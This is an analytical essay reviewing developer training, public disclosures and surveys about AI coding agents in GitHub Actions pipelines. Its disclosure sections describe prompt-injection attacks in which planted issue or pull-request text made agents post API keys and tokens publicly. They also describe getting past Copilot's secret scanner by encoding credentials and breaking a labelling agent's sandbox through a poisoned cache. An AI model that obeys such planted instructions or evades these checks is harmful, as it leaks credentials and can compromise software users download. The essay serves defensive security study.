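Students had to recommend approving, changing or rejecting each skill. They wrote down their recommendation before running an automatic scanner, so that they relied on their own judgement first, and then reconsidered it after seeing the scanner's results. A maintainer faces the same kind of decision when a new line in a workflow file gives an agent another credential, because the agent's prompt and the project's code may not have changed.

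Wen and colleagues noticed in class that students needed help to look beyond the code and ask what they were allowing the agent to do. Eleven of the 22 students answered surveys before and after the activity. Their average confidence rose on all four questions, and they paid more attention to the agent's authority in their later answers.

This is encouraging but weak evidence. The respondents volunteered, there was no comparison group, and students rated their own ability. Each student's written recommendation on three skills is better evidence. If the researchers had scored recommendations on unfamiliar skills before and after the lesson, they could have measured whether students' decisions improved.

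Confidence is an especially poor substitute for a test in this field. *Enabling Secure Coding* (Amburi, Espinha Gasiba and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment by Perry and colleagues in which 33 people programmed with an AI assistant and 14 without one. Those with the assistant wrote less secure code but remained confident in its security. A course that raised confidence without improving skill could make developers more willing to connect an agent to something valuable.

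Amburi and colleagues' own study has the same limitation as the classroom activity. They built a training platform at Siemens and tried it at a workshop for developers in March 2025. Participants first looked alone for flaws in a piece of code, then discussed them with a chatbot, revised their comments and fixed the code. Of the 19 people at the workshop, 18 took part and 14 submitted at least one challenge.

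The survey afterwards covered opinions and confidence. Seven of the 11 more experienced developers felt at least somewhat confident that they could find vulnerabilities, as did five of the seven with less experience. These answers don't show whether either group found more flaws than before. The participants had also just had two days of teaching, so even a test then couldn't have separated the platform's effect from that of the lectures.

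Older research on security games relied heavily on similar answers. In *Raising Security Awareness using Cybersecurity Challenges in Embedded Programming Courses* (2021), participants agreed that the challenges improved their secure coding skills. *CyberSecurity Challenges* (2021) concludes that its game for industrial developers raises awareness, and reports that players enjoyed it. Enjoyment matters because few people finish a voluntary course that bores them, but it doesn't measure skill.

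### Why solving the game isn't proof of learning

AI has made the number of levels a player solves a less reliable measure of what the player learned. Adversa AI's agent completed all five levels of season 4 without a person writing any of the inputs. An employee whose company requires the game could use an agent in the same way and learn almost nothing about agents.

Organisers of security competitions already face this problem. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) studied contests in which teams used language models to solve hacking challenges. Teams that used autonomous agents, with or without human guidance, completed more of the challenges that needed repeated testing and tool use. The final answers couldn't show whether the model or the people deserved the credit.

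The organisers therefore required complete conversation logs or records of what the agent did. A team received no points for a challenge if its record contained the right answer but not the steps that led to it. This makes cheating harder and gives teachers more to examine. The scoring still measures how well a team performed with its tools, and Xi and colleagues acknowledge that educators lack tested ways to evaluate learning in these conditions.

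The problem extends well beyond AI. Wen and colleagues cite a review of cybersecurity education in the United States that found little rigorous evaluation of teaching methods. Another review looked at papers from two computing education conferences and found that fewer than a third shared reusable teaching materials and none shared their data. Researchers who want to compare courses often have to create their own exercises.

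### A direct test for both courses

A fair test of either course would be quite simple. Researchers could randomly split volunteers into two groups and give one group the course before the test and the other group the course afterwards. Everyone would take the test without AI help. The test could use the date library's labelling workflow after someone has added the line that gives the job its publishing token. Participants would state the worst thing a stranger could now do, then change the file so that the agent could still label issues safely.

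The change to the file matters because people can often recognise a good answer that they couldn't produce themselves. Researchers could score it by running the workflow in a temporary repository, much as *GitInject* did. They would check that a legitimate issue still gets the right label and that the agent's job can no longer access the token. The first check is needed because a learner could pass the second by deleting the agent.

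The test should also include an unfamiliar case, such as a harmless-looking job that shares a cache with a release workflow. Otherwise people might just learn to look for the word "token". Teachers could make the exercise more relevant by adding a flaw to each learner's own workflow. *Towards Personalizing Secure Programming Education with LLM-Injected Vulnerabilities* (2026) tried a related method for ordinary code, comparing textbook examples with personalised ones that an AI had made vulnerable. The instructor checked the AI's examples and chose the best for each student, which would be hard to do in a free online course with thousands of people.

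The groups would need to be larger than the classes in the existing studies. If half of the untrained group and 80% of the trained group solved the task, groups of ten would have five and eight successes. A gap at least that large would appear by chance about a third of the time even if the course had no effect. With about 40 people in each group, the researchers would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. To fill both groups, GitHub would need fewer than 1% of the players it has already attracted.

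## A year of public warnings about the same mistake

Most developers who put an agent in a pipeline have probably taken neither course. They are more likely to learn of the danger from a disclosure, a researcher's public account of a security flaw, usually published after the affected company has had time to respond. Between December 2025 and November 2026, four groups published disclosures about agents on GitHub that read text from strangers while having access to credentials. The articles were free and much shorter than a course, so they could have taught a lot of people. Whether they did depends on who read them and what those readers then changed.

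### PromptPwnd, December 2025

Aikido Security, which sells scanning tools, found a pattern in several companies' workflows and named it PromptPwnd. In *PromptPwnd*, Daelman describes a workflow that inserts an issue, a pull request or a commit message into an agent's prompt. The agent has enough tools and credentials to do damage if it follows instructions in that text.

The main example came from Google's repository for Gemini CLI, where an agent sorted new issues. The workflow put each issue's title and body into environment variables, which stops shell injection but not prompt injection. The agent could use only four commands, which printed text or let it view, edit and comment on issues. But the job also held keys for Gemini and Google Cloud and a token that could write to issues and pull requests. A planted instruction got the agent to copy credentials into the text of a public issue,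 so even a short list of harmless-looking commands was enough to leak them. Aikido ran this on a private copy with test credentials, so its claim to the first "real-world demonstration" is slightly overstated.

Google fixed the workflow within four days of Aikido's report. Daelman says at least five Fortune 500 companies were also affected, but doesn't name them because some hadn't yet fixed their workflows. Aikido notified the vendors concerned and released scanning rules along with the article. Everyone else had to learn about the problem from the news, such as *AI Agents Create Critical Supply Chain Risk in GitHub Actions* (Underhill, 2025), published on 4 December.

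Daelman also specifically warned about the setting that lets any GitHub user start Anthropic's component for running Claude, calling it extremely dangerous. Daelman reports that in Aikido's tests, an attacker who could start such a workflow could almost always get a privileged GitHub token. Cline's maintainers added a triage workflow with this setting on 21 December, 17 days after Underhill's report. There is no public evidence of whether they had read the warning.

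### Comment and Control, April 2026

Security researcher Aonan Guan published the next disclosure on 15 April after working with researchers from Johns Hopkins University. *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (Guan, 2026) describes attacks on three agents in which the attacker uses GitHub both to give the agents instructions and to collect the stolen credentials.

The first attack targeted Claude Code Security Review, an Anthropic component that looks for flaws in pull requests. It put the pull request's title straight into the prompt, placed no limits on Claude's tools and passed every environment variable to Claude. A malicious title caused Claude to publish its API key and the job's token in a comment, presented as a security finding. This mainly endangered projects that had chosen a trigger that gives pull requests from forks access to secrets. In the second attack,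 text disguised as a "trusted content" section caused Google's Gemini CLI Action to post its API key on an issue.

GitHub's Copilot agent was harder to attack because GitHub had added three protections that didn't depend on the model. It removed credentials from the environment of the agent's shell, scanned the agent's changes for secrets and blocked most outside connections. Guan got past all three. Other processes on the machine still held the credentials, a simple encoding hid them from the scanner, and the agent was allowed to send its work to GitHub, where the attacker could read it. This attack also needed a maintainer to assign the issue to Copilot, but the attacker's instruction was in an HTML comment that the maintainer wouldn't see.

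PromptPwnd largely concerned settings that a project could correct in its own workflow file. Many of the flaws Guan found were in the vendors' products, and even a careful maintainer could do little about them except limit the job's credentials or stop using the agent.

The repairs were modest. Anthropic blocked the one command that Guan had used to find the credentials, but he points out that another common command reveals the same information. Google added protective wording to the agent's prompt but didn't change its tools, according to an update from Guan in SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. GitHub called the Copilot problem a known limitation of its design. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* notes that GitHub had published plans in March for more narrowly scoped secrets and a firewall for outgoing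 connections. Guan thinks the attack on Anthropic's reviewer still works in principle, which is reasonable because the reviewer kept its broad access to tools, but he didn't attempt a full bypass of the repair.

### Did the vendors warn their users?

Lyons (2026) reported in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* that all three companies had paid Guan for his findings and that none had published a security advisory or assigned a CVE. A CVE is an entry in a public catalogue of software flaws, which scanners use to detect vulnerable software versions in a project.

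The payments are well documented. Guan lists $100 from Anthropic, $1,337 from Google and $500 from GitHub, and SecurityWeek gives the same amounts. The evidence on advisories is thinner. It comes from Guan and Lyons, and the companies didn't answer Lyons's questions. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* repeats their claim about advisories without adding evidence.

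"Kept quiet" is also slightly unfair to Anthropic, which added a warning to the component's documentation in November 2025, five months before Guan's article. Anthropic wrote that the reviewer isn't hardened against prompt injection and should only review trusted pull requests. It also recommended a GitHub setting that requires a maintainer to approve outside contributors' workflow runs. This was clear advice for anyone installing the component then, but a project that had installed it in September would have had no particular reason to read the page again.

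Guan worried most about users who had pinned the component to an exact version. Security guides recommend pinning because it protects against attacks like one in 2025, when an attacker redirected the version tags of tj-actions/changed-files, a widely used component, to malicious code. Every workflow that used those tags ran the malicious code on its next run, according to *Missing Security-Fix Backporting for GitHub Actions Workflows* (2026). But pinning also keeps out fixes until someone chooses to update, and an advisory gives them a reason to do so.

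Copilot runs on GitHub's own infrastructure, so an advisory would matter less for getting it updated. But fixing an agent doesn't recover a credential it has already leaked, so users still needed to know to check old logs and replace their keys. According to Lyons, an attacker who used the pull-request attack could afterwards restore an innocent title and delete the agent's comment, and the project might never notice.

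The Next Web explains the silence by saying that prompt injection falls between a bug in the code and a behaviour of the model, and that there is no settled procedure for disclosing it. This is only partly convincing, because *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* lists two workflow flaws of this kind that already had CVE numbers by May 2026 and seven more with numbers pending. If a research group's issue-sorting workflow can have a CVE, so can a component from Anthropic.

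Still, advisories would not have helped Cline, because they identify faulty versions of products and Cline's mistake was a line in its own file. Anthropic's component was working as designed when it admitted every GitHub user.

### Novee, August 2026

Elad Meged of Novee Security disclosed flaws in Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex in late July and demonstrated the full attacks at the Black Hat conference in August. Witts (2026) reports in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* that Meged stole pipeline secrets from the vendors' own repositories with default configurations. Keeping the default settings, as a reader of PromptPwnd might have learned to do, was therefore not always enough to protect a pipeline.

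SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* summarises the flaws in each product. Hidden instructions in an issue could make Claude Code run commands on the runner, and a later flaw let it leak data through requests to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Gemini CLI could read credentials from the process that had started it. This flaw, which received the maximum severity score of 10, was much like the one Guan had found in Copilot. In the Codex repository, a workflow that looked for duplicate issues ran two agents, and the first could leave behind a file containing instructions for the second.

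All three vendors issued fixes. Novee also found similar configurations in more than 100 other public repositories. SC Media mentions only a general appeal to companies to review their workflows and limit their tokens, which the owners of those repositories may not have seen.

### Depi, November 2026

The fourth disclosure also concerned the Codex repository. In *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining*, Worty and Madder (2026), two researchers at the security company Depi, examined the workflow that labels new issues. Starting from the text of an issue, they got through the agent's sandbox and used a poisoned cache to reach a point where they say they could have controlled what OpenAI published on npm. Developers download the Codex package millions of times a month. OpenAI gave them permission to publish the account.

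*Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* reproduces a simplified version of the labelling workflow, in which the agent chooses the labels in one job and a separate job applies them, as in the first version of the date library's workflow. This split is sensible because it protects the second job's token, but it doesn't make it safe to run a stranger's commands in the first job. The date library's maintainer gave the agent no tools, whereas Depi's researchers could run code through the labelling agent.

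OpenAI had heard about this workflow before. The same study, published in May, lists it among the flaws its researchers had reported, with the status "acknowledged". Worty and Madder started working together about six months before they published, so they may have found the flaw at roughly the same time as the academic team. The dates therefore don't prove that OpenAI ignored a known problem for six months.

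Depi's platform had also flagged the workflow to the company's customers, who told Depi it must be a false alarm because they couldn't believe Codex would be vulnerable. Depi has an obvious interest in telling this story, but if it's accurate, those customers dismissed the warning because they trusted OpenAI's reputation more than the finding.

### Why the vendors keep appearing

Three of the four disclosures involved repositories belonging to the companies that make the agents. This is partly because researchers focus on these companies, which pay bounties, and a flaw at OpenAI or Google attracts more attention than the same flaw in a date library. The companies also adopted agents early and run many of them in public.

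It still counts against the idea that developers make this mistake only because they know little about AI. The companies employ people who understand prompt injection very well, but those people may have had no part in writing an issue-labelling workflow, and whoever writes one needs to know about tokens, triggers and caches as well as models. General security knowledge doesn't always prevent the mistake either. OWASP's guide to testing the security of mobile apps was among the projects that fixed a flaw after hearing from the academic researchers.

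When a vendor's example contains the mistake, developers copy it into their own projects. Google published a sample workflow in which Gemini read a batch of issues and returned each issue's number and new labels. A later step checked the labels against a permitted list but didn't check the number, so an instruction planted in one issue could change the labels on a different issue or a pull request. More than 100 projects had copied the example or something close to it. Google corrected it after the researchers' report and revised its security guidance, but the correction didn't reach the copies. GitHub's fix to its own template hadn't reached copies either.

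Developers who never read a disclosure still learn from example files, so those files would be a good place for a warning. A comment beside the dangerous setting would appear in every new copy. But the vendor would have to search for existing copies and write to their owners, as the researchers did.

### Telling maintainers one at a time

Direct notification is the only kind of warning with a published count of the results. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* describes attempts to report 187 flaws, and the table breaks down their status as of May 2026. The table assumes that all the responses came from projects that had received a full report.

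| Result | Flaws |
|---|---|
| No private channel, so the researchers sent no details | 102 |
| Full report, no response | 59 |
| Maintainer acknowledged the report | 2 |
| Maintainer accepted the report | 3 |
| Maintainer fixed the flaw | 21 |

The researchers count Google's example as acknowledged rather than fixed, but they also describe the correction, so 22 fixes would also be a fair total. By the lower count, maintainers fixed a quarter of the flaws they had full details of, and 11% of all 187. Some may have fixed flaws later or without replying. Fifteen of the 26 responses concerned small projects whose repositories had fewer than 400 stars, some with almost none.

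A quarter is low for a message that names the file and explains the fix, and a general article would presumably do worse. Non-response was a much bigger obstacle than disagreement, since nearly everyone who answered agreed there was a problem.

One reason for the silence may be that such messages look like spam. *Eradicating the Unseen* (2025) describes trying to notify maintainers across GitHub about a flaw in ordinary code that let outsiders reach files they shouldn't. The researchers used a team member's well-regarded personal account, and some maintainers still took them for spammers. Opening hundreds of issues from one account looks like spam regardless of their content. The researchers got positive feedback after they gave maintainers the full details in public.

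Cline's maintainers likewise acted only after the report was public. Publishing a flaw gets maintainers' attention but also informs attackers, so researchers can't simply skip reporting it privately first.

The advice itself can mislead maintainers. Daelman, like Snyk after the attack on Cline, recommends keeping untrusted text out of prompts, but also reports that attackers could leak the token when Claude fetched the text with its own tools. The academic study adds the key condition that the agent should fetch the issue only through a restricted command.

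### What the repeated discoveries prove

Public warnings may not work, but four disclosures in a year, often about the same companies, are weak evidence of that.

Guan published his article in April 2026, but he had first reported the attack to Anthropic in October 2025, about two months before PromptPwnd appeared. The article is therefore not evidence that Anthropic had ignored Aikido's warning.

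Researchers were also searching harder. Aikido, Novee and Depi all sell security products and benefit from impressive findings, and academic teams had built tools that could test or scan workflows in bulk. Scanning thousands of workflow files will uncover flaws that nobody would have found in 2024, regardless of what maintainers have learned since.

Researchers could also find more vulnerable projects because more projects use agents, even if the share with this flaw is falling. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10,000 workflows used agents in December 2025 and 5% of them, or 500, had the flaw. If 40,000 workflows used agents a year later and only 2% had the flaw, 800 would be vulnerable. There are no reliable figures over time for the number of workflows that use agents or the share with the flaw, but the growth that Nakibly and Babo found in hidden messages to agents suggests that agents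 were becoming more common on GitHub.

When the academic team scanned, 153 flaws were already public but still unfixed, and at least some of the maintainers presumably knew about them. This looks like the strongest evidence of failure, but the scan missed any project that had fixed its workflow after a public report. The 153 flaws could therefore come from most of the projects that received such reports or from only a small share of them.

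Nobody has published the share of readers or affected projects that changed a workflow in response to the public warnings. *Missing Security-Fix Backporting for GitHub Actions Workflows* examines 1,903,191 changes to workflow files in 24,238 projects between 2024 and 2026, running a security scanner on each file before and after the change. It studies whether projects carry security fixes over to the other versions they maintain, which Nx failed to do when it left a vulnerable file on its older branches. The same histories could show whether more projects closed their agents to strangers in the weeks after PromptPwnd than in the weeks before. The count should also include new workflows that opened an agent to everyone, because Cline added its vulnerable workflow after PromptPwnd came out.

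## A survey of 203 developers: awareness without closer checking

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 people who use agents for programming. Those who had heard of a security problem with AI agents were more likely than those who hadn't to let their agents act without checking the actions closely. This comparison is one way to judge whether the public warnings made developers more careful, since nobody has counted the workflows that changed after them.

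The survey covers agents that work alongside a developer, and the comparison is about approving actions. It measures awareness rather than training, and someone who has read about an attack may never have learned how to prevent one.

### Who answered

Wu and colleagues collected responses over five weeks in August and September 2026. They recruited developers first through social media posts and referrals, mainly on LinkedIn, and then through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, to reach developers outside North America. Anyone who gave a valid response could receive $6.

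The researchers excluded most of the 583 submissions. They first removed 122 for reasons such as missing answers, failed attention checks and duplicates, including five in which the respondent identified as a bot or language model. They then removed 251 that were completed in less than 13 minutes; the survey was designed to take 20 to 30. Finally, they read 38 suspicious responses by hand and rejected seven, one of which contained an answer beginning "A strong survey response would be:". That left 203 people, 124 from the social media channel and 79 from Prolific.

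All 251 of the fast responses came through social media, where completion times formed two clusters. The 13-minute limit separates the clusters, so it wasn't arbitrary, though it may have excluded some honest people who work quickly. The main results pointed the same way in both channels, but for the awareness result, some of the estimates from social media alone were too uncertain to rule out no effect.

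The respondents were volunteers and don't represent developers in general. About 64% lived in the United States, 79% used Claude Code, and half used agents every day. Comparisons between groups of respondents are therefore more informative than the overall percentages.

### Careful with code, less careful with actions

Wu and colleagues asked respondents how often they approved each of seven types of agent action without close review. These included reading secrets or other sensitive files, accessing private or regulated data, changing pipeline or production settings, running destructive or privileged commands, and using the internet or connected tools.

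Of the 203 respondents, 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was lowest for reading secrets, at 21%, and highest for using the internet and connected tools, at 36%. Internet access is the part of the lethal trifecta that lets stolen data leave the system, though it may seem routine.

Developers who reviewed code carefully weren't clearly more careful about approving their agents' actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reviewing the code afterwards doesn't replace checking the action, because a command that copies a credential may leave no trace in the code.

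Developers who gave their agents more freedom didn't seem to compensate with other precautions. They tended to approve more actions without close review, and Wu and colleagues found no link between how much freedom developers gave their agents and any of the safeguards in the survey. The researchers acknowledge that approving an action without close review isn't always a mistake. A developer who has run the same test command fifty times, for example, has little reason to study it again.

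### Those who knew of incidents approved more

Almost three-quarters of respondents knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents. The category was broad and included agents writing passwords directly into code, so a respondent could be counted without having heard of prompt injection or the attack on Cline.

The table compares these developers with the 46 who knew of no incident or worrying practice.

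| | Often approved some action without close review | Did not | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew of an incident or worrying practice | 103 (70%) | 44 (30%) | 2.3 to 1 |
| Knew of none | 20 (43%) | 26 (57%) | 0.8 to 1 |

The odds in the last column are the number of developers who approved actions without close review divided by the number who didn't. An odds ratio divides one group's odds by the other's, so a ratio of 1 means that the groups don't differ. Here the ratio is about 3, although the aware developers were only about 1.6 times as likely to do this (70% compared with 43%).

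Wu and colleagues then adjusted for how often and how long respondents had used agents and for the channel that brought them to the survey. The odds ratio fell slightly, to 2.76 (95% confidence interval 1.32 to 5.78). If 43% of developers who know of no incident approve some action without close review, that ratio implies that about 68% of similar developers who know of one do the same. The ends of the interval imply about 50% and 82%. The interval is wide mainly because so few respondents knew of no incident, so the true gap could be modest or very large.

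### What the adjustment leaves out

The most obvious explanation is that people who use agents heavily both hear about more incidents and approve more actions. Adjusting for how often and how long people have used agents seems to remove only a small part of the gap. But the survey didn't measure how many approval requests developers receive, and one daily user may get five a day while another gets two hundred.

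Such a difference could hide a small benefit of awareness, as an invented example shows. Suppose awareness lowers the share of developers who approve without close review from 80% to 75% among those who get many requests, and from 35% to 30% among those who get few. To produce the survey's 70% for aware developers and 43% for the others, about 89% of the aware developers would have to get many requests, but only 18% of the others. That is possible, but it would be a surprisingly large difference between people who use agents equally often.

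Causation could also run the other way. A developer who approves nearly everything is more likely to see an agent do something alarming, and so to know of an incident. The survey was done at a single time, so it can't show whether people learned of the incident before or after they began approving nearly everything.

Self-reporting is another problem, because people who know what can go wrong may have a stricter idea of what "close review" means and admit more often to falling short of it. To check for respondents who give the same answer to everything, Wu and colleagues left out the 12 people who rated all seven types of action the same, and the association didn't change.

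It is reasonable to conclude from the survey that developers who know of the danger don't reliably check more closely as a result. If awareness alone made a big difference, the survey would probably have shown some sign of it, but awareness was associated with less close checking. It would still be wrong to conclude that reading about attacks makes developers careless.

### Worry, safeguards and diffs

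Most respondents were worried as well as informed. 68% were very or extremely concerned about leaked secrets, and 62% about unsafe commands. More concerned respondents were more likely to have some privacy habits, such as removing sensitive details from a prompt. But Wu and colleagues tested 80 possible links between a concern and a safeguard and found none that was statistically significant. The tests could have missed a weak link, especially since most respondents were so concerned that their answers varied little.

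Sixty-three per cent of respondents required approval or a warning before risky actions, 53% restricted what their agents could access, and 50% required an extra human review for high-risk changes. Only 20% logged or audited what their agents did. Restricting access is the most useful of these safeguards for an agent in a pipeline because it works when nobody is watching. Logs make it much easier for a maintainer who receives a report like the one Khan sent to Cline to find out whether someone has already used the flaw.

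Developers working on high-stakes systems weren't more careful either. For six of the seven types, the 65 respondents who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving actions without close review more often than the other respondents did.

Inspecting diffs did go with more careful approval. A diff shows line by line what has changed in a file, and 56% of respondents inspected diffs when they reviewed an agent's code. These developers less often gave quick approval to four types of action: reading secrets, accessing private data, changing pipeline or production settings, and running destructive or privileged commands. The differences were moderate. In a random pair with one developer from each group, the one who inspected diffs would be the more careful approver about 63% to 66% of the time, depending on the action and counting ties as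 half. Chance would give 50%.

Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives developers something concrete to check before they approve. This explanation fits changes to pipeline settings, which are in a file, but it is less convincing for reading a secret, which changes no file. The people who inspect diffs may also just be more careful in general. The researchers tested 76 links between review habits and approval and found only six. One of these was in the opposite direction, as developers who consulted documentation more often were more likely to let agents read secrets without close review. Teaching developers to inspect diffs is still useful and takes little effort, but the survey doesn't prove that it would change how they treat other actions.

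### Why approval requests get little attention

People ignored permission requests long before agents made them. Wu and colleagues cite a 2012 study of Android phones by Felt and colleagues, which showed that displaying a request doesn't ensure users understand it. They also cite a 2015 brain-imaging study by Anderson and colleagues on how people pay less attention to a warning they have seen repeatedly.

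Coding agents make such requests far more often than a phone does. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of them, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97%. A high rate proves little by itself, because most requests are for harmless commands that users are right to approve. Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. But people often reject a plan because they want different software, so this doesn't show that they check plans for danger.

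An experiment in the same announcement provides better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company and had them work with Claude in a test environment. At some point in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one request. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

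About five out of six testers missed the command even early on, so fatigue can't be the main reason they missed it, although it seems to explain the later drop. Shorter sessions would not solve the problem. The testers may have been less careful than developers at work, since the environment was artificial and their own files were never at risk. Anthropic also used these results to justify replacing manual approval with an automatic check that it sells as part of its product. Even if developers at work do several times better, they would still miss many dangerous commands.

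Some requests are also hard to judge however closely a developer reads them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. In 80 of them the user had allowed the agent to act without asking, and in 31 the user had approved a request that didn't explain its effect. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. The developer in the 0DIN demonstration would have faced the same difficulty. The effects of a command are harder to see than those of a file edit, but according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most requests in current products show only the raw command on a single line, while requests to edit a file often come with a diff.

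For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 77% said they paid more attention when a request involved writing or deleting something or gaining extra privileges, so many people do try to save their attention for risky actions.

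One of the interviewees had become more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents. This is an exception to the pattern in the larger survey, and it shows that awareness can change behavior. But the same interviewee described reading and approving every request as exhausting. A warning may make someone careful for a while without making the checking easier to keep up.

### Watching instead of approving

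Surveys depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. Usage records avoid that problem. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's agents. Experienced users of Claude Code more often let it act without asking for approval, but they also interrupted it more often. The shift away from approving each action may partly reflect people adjusting the settings to their taste, since Claude Code then asked for approval by default.

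These usage records suggest a kinder interpretation of the awareness result, in which developers who know the risks have decided that approval requests are a poor safeguard and started watching the agent's work instead. Wu and colleagues consider this possible, and 57% of their respondents said they watched the output and stepped in when needed. But people mostly stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or chosen a bad approach. Only 34% did so because it was about to run a risky or destructive command, and an agent that quietly copies a token might give them no reason to interrupt. The usage records can't confirm this interpretation because they don't show what the users knew about security.

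### Knowledge that stays unused

*From Preventive to Reactive* looks at awareness and behaviour in the same people. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional software engineers about security and then watched 14 of them complete a programming task with Gemini CLI. The engineers could choose to add a feature, start a new project or fix a bug. The task descriptions didn't mention security, so the researchers could see whether the engineers raised it themselves.

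None of the 14 mentioned security in their first request to the agent, although they had just discussed it in an interview. Only two found security problems that the task hadn't pointed out. One, with about a year and a half of experience, noticed that the new feature would let any user edit another user's profile. The other asked the agent whether any security concerns remained, and it raised one he hadn't considered. More experienced engineers missed similar problems, and experience in general didn't predict who would succeed.

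Bappy and colleagues argue that AI assistants move security thinking from writing code to reviewing it, but they can't establish this because they didn't observe anyone working without an assistant. The stakes were also low, and one engineer said he would not have been satisfied with the same result in his real job. Still, the researchers watched people work, whereas the larger survey relied on self-reports. The sessions show that people who can explain a risk in conversation may not think of it when it matters.

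A few of the engineers had already limited what their agents could do. One had taken away his agent's permission to write files after it repeatedly made changes he didn't want, so he no longer had to remember to guard against them each time. Maintainers need to restrict agents in pipelines in the same way, preferably before anything goes wrong.

### From approving commands to writing a workflow

The survey's 70% is not an estimate of how many aware maintainers would configure a pipeline badly, because configuring a pipeline differs from judging commands as they come up. A developer at a keyboard judges one command at a time, often in the middle of other work, and knows what task the agent is doing. A maintainer writing a workflow has time to think and ask a colleague, without a tiring stream of requests, but has to anticipate every command that a stranger's text might cause.

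Setting rules in advance isn't necessarily easier than judging single actions. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. The rules participants wrote blocked fewer of the agent's excessive actions than case-by-case approval did. Most of these rules told the agent to ask the participant when the time came, which postpones the decision, and in a pipeline nobody is there to make it later. In an unattended run, Claude Code ends the process if its automatic check repeatedly blocks the agent.

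Developers can also carry habits from interactive use into a workflow. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 half of the active users of Claude Code's terminal program had written a rule that lets it run certain shell commands without asking. Many of these rules allow any Python or Node program, which in practice is almost the same as allowing every command. A developer may accept this on a laptop to avoid interruptions, but in a workflow that strangers can start, the same rule gives those strangers the shell access that Cline's triage agent had.

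A developer makes both kinds of decision at once when approving an agent's edit to the workflow file itself. Changing pipeline settings was one of the seven types of action in the survey, and a developer who approves such a change without close review may be giving an unattended agent a new trigger, tool or credential. If the maintainer of the date library asks a coding agent to "fix the labelling job", the diff would show the line that adds the publishing token, but that line could be one of several in the proposed change. The project could require a second person to approve every change to a workflow file, so that someone who hasn't been answering the agent's requests all day has a chance to notice the line.

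## Trials of security training, reminders and rewards

A search of research preprints from June 2025 onwards found no controlled trial of training developers to set up agents in pipelines. None of the five papers it returned tested training, although a trial may have appeared elsewhere.

The most relevant trials tested hospital staff on fraudulent emails and programmers on password storage, and one offered student teams bonus marks for safer code. These trials measured what people did rather than how confident they felt, so they are better evidence than most course evaluations, but none involved writing a pipeline workflow.

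### Phishing lessons at a hospital system

Phishing emails trick people into opening a harmful link or giving away a password. Many employers send their staff harmless imitations and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) studied 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, who received one imitation in each of eight months in 2023.

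UC San Diego Health randomly assigned the employees to five groups of about 3,950 people. The table shows what each group saw after a click and the simple average of its click rates for the ten emails.

| Group | What appeared after a click | Average click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Control | An error page | 13.8% |
| Generic static | A page of general tips | 12.2% |
| Generic interactive | Questions about an example email | 11.9% |
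| Contextual static | Tips about the email the employee had received | 12.0% |
| Contextual interactive | Questions about the email the employee had received | 12.1% |

On average, the click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower in the four training groups than in the control group. After adjusting for differences such as the email and the month, Ho and colleagues estimated an odds ratio of 0.905 (95% confidence interval 0.863 to 0.950), so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But which email employees received affected the click rate far more than training did. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a message about a suspended Outlook account, while 31% clicked on one about the vacation policy. Over the eight months, 56% of the employees clicked at least once.

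The effect was small partly because few people received a proper lesson. Only those who clicked saw one, typically about a tenth of the staff in any round. More than half of the lessons ended within ten seconds, and employees completed 24% of them. The 1.7 points therefore measure the benefit of running the programme, which an employer needs to know before buying it. They don't show how much a lesson helps someone who reads it, which a teacher would also want to know.

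The evidence on that is weaker. In the interactive groups, employees who had completed at least one lesson had 19% lower odds of later clicking than those who hadn't. Completing a static lesson made no clear difference, and each additional static lesson was associated with 18.5% higher odds of clicking. Every extra 30 seconds on the page was associated with slightly higher odds of clicking in the static groups and no clear change in the interactive ones.

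Ho and colleagues recognise that people who finish lessons may differ from those who don't. They still think the interactive lessons probably taught something, because such a difference should have made the static lessons look effective too. This argument isn't fully convincing, because an employee could complete a static page by scrolling to a button at the end but had to answer every question to complete an interactive one, which probably took a more conscientious person. The random assignment allows a fairer comparison, and the interactive and static groups clicked about equally often.

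All staff also had to take a longer online course every year. Those who had taken it within the past month clicked about as often as those who had taken it more than a year before, which suggests that a recent course gave no extra protection. Nobody was exempt from the course, so this comparison can't show whether it had a lasting effect on everyone. In earlier studies that Ho and colleagues review, training raised scores on security quizzes, but the gain disappeared within four to five months, and in one study within a month.

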